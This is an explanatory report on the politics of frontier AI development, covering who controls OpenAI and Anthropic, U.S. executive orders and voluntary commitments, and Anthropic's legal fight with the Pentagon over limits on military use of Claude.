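# The politics of artificial intelligence development and who decides how superhuman AI is built

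## Who currently decides how advanced AI is built

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building machines that do what people need intelligence to do, such as writing, planning and proving theorems. A few companies, most of them American, make the most capable AI systems. Several of them are trying to build superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Governments, courts, investors and voters now contest the companies' right to decide whether and how to build it.

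An AI model is a very large set of numbers that computers adjust during training until the model can predict text and carry out tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model can stop being one within months. The companies that train frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers, or labs. Above all, they need compute, the computing power used to train and run models, which comes from specialised chips in large data centres.

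The word "superintelligence" has become ambiguous in the United States. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described this as rebranding AI with an existing term of art. The law firm Wiley Rein pointed out in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the official term uses the statutory definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, including spam filters. No product on sale is yet superintelligent in the older sense.

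Even the models on sale can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes how the proof was checked. The models are weaker at judgment. When the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own office work, none met its standard for employees, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

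Universities have almost no part in building such systems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable models for 2025, of which companies made 87, or 91.6 percent, and universities working alone made one. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The count comes from a list that Epoch AI compiles by hand. A model can be included because it is heavily cited or historically interesting, so the list covers more organisations than are at the frontier. Anthropic had only seven entries, but its Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra now top Epoch AI's capability index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compared an earlier set of models, and the same two companies had the three highest scores.

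### From funding to release

In the United States, the company that develops a frontier model makes nearly all the decisions about it: whether to fund and train it, which values it should learn, whether to test it, use it internally and release it, and which uses to permit or forbid.

Most funding for AI development is private. The business news site Quartz, citing the Stanford index, put private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, although the Chinese figure leaves out large state funds. Investors decide whether to fund a company, and its board and executives decide which models to spend the money on. Boards differ widely in whom they answer to.

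Developers need no federal licence to train a model. In June 2026 Trump issued an order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under one of its clauses, the section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Congress could still create such a requirement. Developers choose a model's size, data and training method, and they need not disclose much about any of them. They released 80 of the 95 models in the Stanford count without training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training time of some of their biggest models.

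Choosing a model's values is part of training it. OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in its Model Spec and Anthropic does so in its constitution, and neither company needs anyone else's approval. Their choices can differ in substance. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained his company's looser approach to safety guardrails by saying that people should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for what AI brings them. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes this remark as an example of a choice nobody elected him to make.

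Developers also largely set the terms on which their models are tested. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026. METR (2026) disclosed in its published summary that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the summary. The federal government has a testing centre inside the Commerce Department, but developers choose whether to submit models to it. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) puts the centre's budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs.

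A company can use a model internally before the public knows it exists. Critics worry most about companies using models for AI research, because this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors and each generation speeds up the next. Anthropic has a written policy for this, which includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if the company sees or expects capabilities improving twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of the company, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

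Outsiders cannot easily settle that disagreement. METR's researchers had unusual access to Anthropic for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then used its right to redact most of the evidence they found most informative. Its reason was that the details could help other developers speed up, which is a serious concern if one fears a race. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. But Anthropic wrote the threshold, holds the evidence and judges when it has crossed that threshold.

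Developers decide how much access to a model they give, and to whom. OpenAI gave *GPT-6 Astra* to a limited set of organisations first and to paying subscribers over the following days, on its own timetable. Under the June 2026 order, a developer may give the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before passing it to other trusted partners. Most often, as with 45 of the 95 models of 2025, a developer keeps the model on computers it controls and sells access through an interface. It can then set terms of use, watch for breaches and cut customers off. A customer as large as the Department of Defense may refuse those terms, which is how it came into conflict with Anthropic.

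### How others can intervene

Owners have the most direct way to influence how a company builds AI. Shareholders with enough votes can replace directors, who can replace the chief executive, and large investors can attach conditions to their money. According to Kornbluh, Anthropic is now a listed company valued at $1.5 trillion. Anyone can therefore buy a share, but a small holding gives almost no influence.

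Congress can regulate every developer with a single statute, but it has passed no general law on frontier models, and states have begun to pass their own laws. Kornbluh lists proposals before Congress that would ban recursive self-improvement, require a working off switch for the most powerful models, or require government-assigned testers to check a model before its release or broad internal use. A president can act faster by executive order, but an order is weaker than a statute. It directs federal agencies, can impose duties on private companies only where an existing statute gives the president that power, and can be revoked by the next president in a day.

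Some of the government's strongest powers over AI come from purchasing and export controls rather than AI laws. As a buyer, it can demand features or take its money elsewhere. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 told the national security agencies to obtain the most advanced frontier models and ensure that any they adopt are steerable and controllable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government can also require companies to get a licence before sending chips, software or technical knowledge abroad. The chip industry is so concentrated that a rule for a few firms affects almost everyone. Nvidia accounts for over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's index, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading chips. Export rules can also apply to models, as they did to Anthropic's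 in June 2026.

Courts act only when somebody sues. A judge may then block a government order, enforce a company's founding documents or award damages, usually after the disputed decision has taken effect. Kornbluh notes that under recent Supreme Court rulings, the president may dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will, and judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of a vague statute. Congress therefore has to write a rule in detail if it wants the rule to last.

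Local governments have some influence over AI development because compute needs land and electricity. The United States has 5,427 data centres, and a county can block new ones on its territory by refusing planning permission, but this gives it no say over the models that run elsewhere. Elections change who holds these public powers, but slowly, and voters who care about AI have to choose between candidates who also differ on many other issues.

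### Binding rules and promises

A rule is binding if the law obliges a company to follow it and somebody can enforce it. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law obliges the company to keep. The distinction isn't always clear, since the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a firm that deceives its customers about its practices, and a company may volunteer because it fears something worse. But a company can usually withdraw or rewrite a promise without asking anyone. The Congressional Research Service sees three ways in which the voluntary testing scheme of June 2026 could leave gaps: a major developer declines to take part, the criteria cover too few models, or the review is too short to find the danger. However, officials can set up such a scheme in weeks and change it as models change, and companies may show more to a partner than to a regulator.

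Since 2023, federal policy has relied mostly on promises from AI companies. In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to test their models before release and share information about risks. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he signed another, published in the Federal Register (2025), that made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and told officials to identify and undo agency actions under Biden's order that conflicted with that policy.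 Trump has continued to favor speed, writing in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that December that AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". When the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, the vice president praised working with them instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Days later Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that includes the vice president and the treasury secretary, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

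### Power and the right to decide

This section has so far described power, which is different from legitimacy, the right to decide. A person or body can have one without the other. A developer that owns the chips and employs the researchers can train a model whether or not it has any right to impose the risks on everyone else. A legislature may have every right to regulate AI but lack the staff to do it.

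The best case for company control rests on ownership and knowledge. People may ordinarily build what they like with their own money, and the engineers who train a model understand it better than any official. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate when people do better by following it than by following their own judgment, and a careful lab might claim to pass that test. Competition also constrains companies, because customers can leave. The case is weakest when harm falls on people who were never customers. Anthropic warned in its share filing, which Kornbluh quotes, that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify".

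A government can answer that only it has both an electoral mandate and the means to bind every company equally. This argument is stronger for a law that Congress has debated than for a private meeting at the White House. Austin objects to federal policy because officials chose it without a legislative decision, an open process or a vote.

Advocates of public control appeal to what political theorists call the "all-affected" principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, observes that people may be free to choose anything a screen offers and still have hardly any influence over who decides what it offers. Polls suggest that Americans want more of that influence. Austin cites surveys in which 57 percent favour immediate federal regulation and 86 percent would support independent safety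 standards even if these slowed development. But answering a poll requires no sacrifice, and the results are a poor guide to what people would choose after hearing the evidence. The principle also applies more widely than its American advocates tend to acknowledge, since most of the people superintelligence would affect cannot vote in the United States.

The argument for rapid development is instead about results. If AI can cure diseases, each year of delay harms people who could have been cured, and if a hostile state would otherwise build it first, restraint at home does not make the country safer. Someone can hold this view and still want Congress or the public to be the one who decides to hurry.

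Ten disputes, most of them from 2025 and 2026, test these claims. To make them comparable, the same five questions are asked of each: who decided; on what authority (ownership, a contract, a statute, an order or a vote); who could object, and whether the objection changed anything; what part the public had, whether as voters, neighbours, customers or members of a panel; and whether anyone could reverse the decision afterwards. The power to object can be limited. METR could report that Anthropic had withheld evidence, but could not make the company publish any. Decisions also differ in how reversible they are. A president can cancel an order, and a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own machines, but nobody can recall the copies of a model once it has been published for anyone to download.

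## OpenAI and Anthropic: who controls the companies

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic thought it too risky to let shareholders choose the directors of a company that might build superintelligence, because shareholders want profit and most of the people a dangerous model could harm own no shares. Both companies therefore gave power over their boards to people with little or no financial stake in the business. OpenAI's directors fired the chief executive in November 2023, and within a week most of those who had done so agreed to leave the board.

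### OpenAI's nonprofit board

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. A nonprofit has no owners and must spend its money on its stated purpose. OpenAI's stated purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most valuable work better than people, benefits all of humanity. Donors pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI received only about $130 million, far too little to pay for the computing power it wanted.

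In 2019 OpenAI, a nonprofit, created a "capped-profit" subsidiary that could take money from investors. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and had committed about $13 billion by 2023, but it had no seat on the board. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary, and they owed their duty to the mission rather than to investors. They also chose their own successors, so no shareholder could vote them out.

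On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave almost no further explanation. They needed nobody's permission, and Microsoft heard the news only minutes before the public did.

Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave, according to Fortune (2026). Many also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. In an open letter, they complained that the directors had told managers that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, also signed the letter.

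Altman returned after four days, and three of the four directors left the board. No court had ruled against them, but they could not force employees to stay. Microsoft had the computing power, the cash and a licence to OpenAI's technology, so it could have rebuilt much of the company in-house.

People still disagree about why the directors acted. Fortune mentions reports that safety concerns played a part. The lawyers who conducted an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust instead (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). They also concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, although Altman's conduct did not oblige them to remove him.

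### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI still needed more money than investors would give to a company with capped returns. In December 2024 it proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Under that first plan, the nonprofit would have kept shares and given money away, but lost control of the company.

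The attorneys general of Delaware and California, both elected officials, could go to court to block OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control of the company. A charity has no shareholders who could sue its directors for misusing its assets, so American states give that job to their attorneys general. Both had authority over OpenAI's nonprofit because it is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California. OpenAI negotiated with them for months and in May 2025 agreed that the nonprofit would stay in control.

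The restructuring took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the new company. Microsoft received about 27 percent, and employees and other investors received the remaining 47 percent. The foundation also received the right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns.

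The foundation can control OpenAI's board with 26 percent of the votes, which would not normally be enough, because it alone appoints the company's directors and may remove any of them. Stokel-Walker traces this power to a memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Under the same memorandum, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee may order changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI also promised Bonta that it would stay in California.

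Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, set similar conditions but went further on one. When the company's directors decide safety or security questions, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. Jennings also required advance notice of major governance changes and gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was such a director from the start. In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, who attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

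Most of the other foundation directors still sit on both boards, so they are largely supervising themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the charity better than earlier proposals did, but that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Normally, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, on the advice of an internal group. To stop a dangerous release, the committee has to learn of the danger in time and overrule the decision. Aprill also pointed out that OpenAI need not publish much about how it governs itself, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the committee is doing its job.

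Musk also tried to hold OpenAI to its original purpose. He left its board in 2018 and sued the company and Altman in 2024, arguing that they had betrayed the charitable mission he had donated to. A jury rejected his $150 billion claim in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). An appeal is unlikely to undo the restructuring, because judges can correct errors of law but rarely reopen a jury's view of the facts. The verdict also makes the two attorneys general more important. They can still sue if OpenAI breaks its undertakings, and voters in two states can replace them, which is about as close as the public comes to having a say in who runs the company. But restoring the 2019 structure would be very hard, because investors now own shares that somebody would have to take away or buy back.

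### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It has never been a charity, so no attorney general could demand conditions like those OpenAI accepted. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its founders did not think this legal form was enough. Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the form lets directors consider the public but does not make them answerable to the public, since only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them.

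In 2023 Anthropic created a new class of stock, Class T, and gave all of it to a trust. The stock carries no claim on profits, but its holder can elect and remove some of the directors. Under the original schedule, the trust would choose one of five directors, then two, then three (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The board has since grown to seven, and the trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

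The trust has five seats, and trustees may have no financial interest in Anthropic. The company's board chose the first five after a year of interviews. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. Only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remains from the original group, which included Christiano, now at OpenAI's foundation. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November. None of the four current trustees made a career in AI research, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the trust now looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI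 safety (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

The trustees do not run the company. Anthropic told investors that they have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), although Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) credits the trust with the power to stop company decisions. The trustees would have to act through the directors they choose. Anthropic must also notify them before it takes certain steps, including transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous writer's reading of the company's September 2026 charter. A trustee who objected could then press the directors to vote against the step, or help to replace them.

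The trustees have limited power over one of the four seats. When they appoint the "designated" director, or remove that director without alleging misconduct, a committee of Anthropic's board can withhold its approval and put the decision to an employee vote, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 explained in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). The trust has a majority of only one, so it would lose control of the board if it lost control of this seat.

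Who can change the trust is harder to establish, because Anthropic kept the trust agreement private for three years. In 2023 it disclosed only that "sufficiently large supermajorities" of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise over time. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that without the figures nobody could tell whether the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Longterm Wiki's automated check of an older charter gives some of those figures. From November 2025, a change required the holders of 85 percent of the voting power, or a separate procedure requiring agreement from 75 percent of the founders' voting stock. On the 85 percent route, holders of a little over 15 percent could block a change.

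The September 2026 charter no longer contained such an override, loops found, and Class T stock could become ordinary stock only if the trust agreed. Any remaining way to dissolve the trust was therefore likely to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic finally filed with its prospectus in October. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Outside shareholders cannot do so alone, since they no longer have a majority of any vote.

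### What the stock offering changed

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) describes the offering as the largest of its kind ever. When the sale closed, Anthropic (2026) announced that it comprised 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $94 billion. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of stock privately. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees and the money that went to existing shareholders who sold stock.

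Most of the buyers' money came with little power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus in which it described itself to investors, set out five classes of stock:

| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9 percent of the general vote | Yes |
| F | The founders' company (one share) | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
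| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The general vote decides most questions put to shareholders, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Seven founders control the Class F vote and decide by majority how to cast it. Four founders can therefore outvote every other shareholder, as Wise (2026) observes in *Anthropic IPO Live*.

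Public shareholders can decide an election for one of those three seats only when the founders are deadlocked. If four founders back a candidate, the Class F votes give her 50.1 percent of the total and she wins, even if every holder of Class A stock, including the other three founders, votes against her. If one of her four supporters abstains, the founders have no majority, and the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If she has 30 percent of the Class A votes, she then gets about 15 percentage points from each class, or 30 percent of the total, and loses.

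The trust's majority matters when the directors vote. If the board had to decide whether to release a profitable but dangerous model, the trust's four directors could stop it by four votes to three. But when Anthropic filed its prospectus in October, the trustees had left one of their four seats vacant and so had no majority. The vote would have been three to three, and under the September charter the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have broken the tie unless he had a conflict of interest. It is also unclear whether a release decision would reach the board. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to refer such decisions to it.

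The offering mainly moved power from investors to founders. Before it, holders of common stock elected two directors, and investors with voting preferred stock elected one, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. Anthropic had created an investors' seat in 2023 so that their views would be "directly represented on the board into the future". The founders now control the election of all three directors. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic asked existing shareholders to approve the new structure. People who bought shares in November had no say in it.

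Founder control is common among technology companies. Of the 31 that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures quoted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic's version is unusual because the founders keep their votes even if they give away nearly all their wealth. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake. The Class F share lapses if the founders' company has fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no end date, so the trust should become more powerful as the founders leave.

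Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that holders of Class A stock "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that shareholders vote on. It also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such warnings also protect the company, because investors can sue if a prospectus leaves out a known danger. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had still played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He noted that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, while Anthropic's business plan depends on recursive self-improvement, without which the company expects to lose to its rivals. On his reading, Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

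### Whether the mission can come before profit

Both companies say these structures let them put the mission first when it conflicts with profit, and the law allows that. Directors of a public benefit corporation may refuse a profitable step, such as releasing a model they consider dangerous, and a court will normally accept their decision if they were well informed and had no personal interest in it. At Anthropic, the seven founders' control adds to this protection because investors cannot vote them out. The company argues that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

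The same freedom also protects directors who choose profit. They have to balance shareholders' interests, the interests of the people affected and the public purpose, but the law does not rank these. Only shareholders can sue directors for getting the balance wrong, even if a model harms other people. In a listed Delaware company, the shareholders who sue need a combined stake of 2 percent or $2 million, whichever is less. At the offering price, $2 million would buy about 24,000 Anthropic shares. Of the rules described here, only Delaware's condition that OpenAI's directors ignore profit on safety questions puts the mission first. Jennings would have to enforce it, probably without seeing most of the relevant discussions.

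OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive in November 2023 supports part of the defence. The directors had no financial interest in OpenAI, then one of the world's most valuable private companies, and investors who had committed billions had no legal way to stop them. That would be very unlikely at a company whose shareholders elect the board.

It more strongly supports the objection that investors can withdraw their money and staff can leave even when they have no vote. Microsoft did not need a seat on OpenAI's board, because it could hire the staff and already had the computers. If the directors had held out, they would have been left running an almost empty company while its former employees built the same technology at Microsoft, under a board that answers to ordinary shareholders. Anyone who thought OpenAI's mission mattered had reason to avoid that outcome.

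Other mission-minded boards have run into similar trouble. Fortune compares OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream maker whose independent board kept control of its social mission after the consumer goods group Unilever bought it. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, and seven American states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings in Unilever in protest. Unilever later sold the Israeli business to a local company, which continued the sales despite the board's decision.

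Anthropic's main suppliers are in a position rather like Microsoft's in 2023. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, nearly all in non-voting shares. They and others also sell or finance the compute that Anthropic depends on. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google can make some of its funding conditional on Anthropic's revenue, and that the interest rate on notes Anthropic issues to the chip company Broadcom rises from 9 to 13 percent during a breach of the agreement. If the board withheld a profitable model, Anthropic could therefore lose financing just as it lost sales. Zinner cautions that having such rights does not show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

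On the other hand, Anthropic now has a great deal of cash. The $117 billion from the offering would cover the about $70.7 billion it must pay under its contracts in the year from October 2026, with some $46 billion left over. Its directors can therefore refuse a profitable step more easily than OpenAI's could, at least for a year or so. Refusing will be harder later, because the company has roughly $900 billion of total commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and must keep growing to meet them.

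Employees are harder to predict. Anthropic's staff have a small formal say through their Class E stock, which they lose if they join a competitor, but this does not stop them from leaving. They could threaten to leave to resist the trust, or to make executives obey it. In 2023 OpenAI's directors gave staff little reason to side with them. The independent review found that a loss of trust between the board and Sam Altman led to his dismissal, so the episode was not a clean test of safety against profit. A safety committee that halted a single model and published its evidence would ask much less of employees than a board that had just dismissed their leader without explaining why.

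## Anthropic against the Pentagon: who sets limits on military use

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use its model Claude for anything the law allowed. The company would not permit mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring Anthropic a risk to national security under two statutes. One federal court has since struck down the first declaration as an illegal punishment for criticising the government, and another has upheld the second.

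### The contract and the ultimatum

In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts, most of which were undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic later made a separate version for them, Claude Gov, with looser terms than other customers get, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The terms always prohibited the two disputed uses. The Pentagon nevertheless cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

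The prohibitions were purely contractual. Once Anthropic had delivered a model, the company could not see what the military asked the model to do, and could not alter the model or shut it down. If an official broke the terms, Anthropic might never find out.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, given the harm a mistake could cause, and that AI changed what was possible in surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

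The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the two sides were fighting over who could rule out these uses, and no planned operation depended on the outcome.

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile because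 together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next afternoon, President Trump posted on social media an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing up to six months where it was already in use. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power, are military contractors, so the order, read literally, threatened the whole company and not only its $200 million agreement.

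### Two statutes and two courts

A supply-chain-risk designation lets an agency exclude a supplier because somebody could use its products to spy on or sabotage government systems. Officials more often apply the label to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, as Croxton (2026) noted in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. Hegseth's formal notices to Anthropic, dated 3 March, relied on two statutes:

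| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Congress's concern in 2010 about attacks on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function "or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
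| Where a company can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Latest ruling | Lin struck down the designation on 27 August | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on 25 September |

Because Congress had assigned challenges under the 2018 law to a single court, Anthropic had to bring two cases. It filed both on 9 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

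Neither statute mentions a boycott. Section 3252 covers only sensitive national security systems and the equipment that goes into them. It gives the defence secretary no power over other agencies' purchases or over contractors' purchases for unrelated work. It also requires him to find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

### The litigation

On 26 March Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues, against both the section 3252 designation and Trump's ban. She called the Pentagon's position "Orwellian", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). The government appealed.

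On 8 April three judges of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during the war with Iran. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, contractors meanwhile could not use Claude on defence contracts, although Lin's injunction let them use it elsewhere.

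On 27 August Lin gave summary judgment for Anthropic, deciding the case without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids, and had penalised it without the prior notice and hearing that the Fifth Amendment requires. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under section 3252. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his authority.

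The government set out most of its reasoning in a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March, after Trump and Hegseth had announced the penalties. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. By August the government had retreated from the claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin concluded that the only reason left was the government's distrust of Anthropic. Michael had also complained in the memorandum of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Lin found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic".

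The Pentagon's conduct made its fears hard to believe. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a revised contract and told him they were "very close". In April, according to press reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

Lin left the Pentagon "free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and it had already begun replacing Anthropic's technology. In June Michael said that the department was about two-thirds of the way through the replacement, according to MeriTalk. Outside the Pentagon, the ruling set aside decisions by eight agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, to stop using Anthropic's products. It also set aside the boycott of Anthropic by military contractors.

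On 2 September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic", after a separate dispute in June over exports of two of its models. Michael publicly contradicted him the next day, saying the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", as Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*. Michael was right about the law, because Lin had no power over the section 4713 designation.

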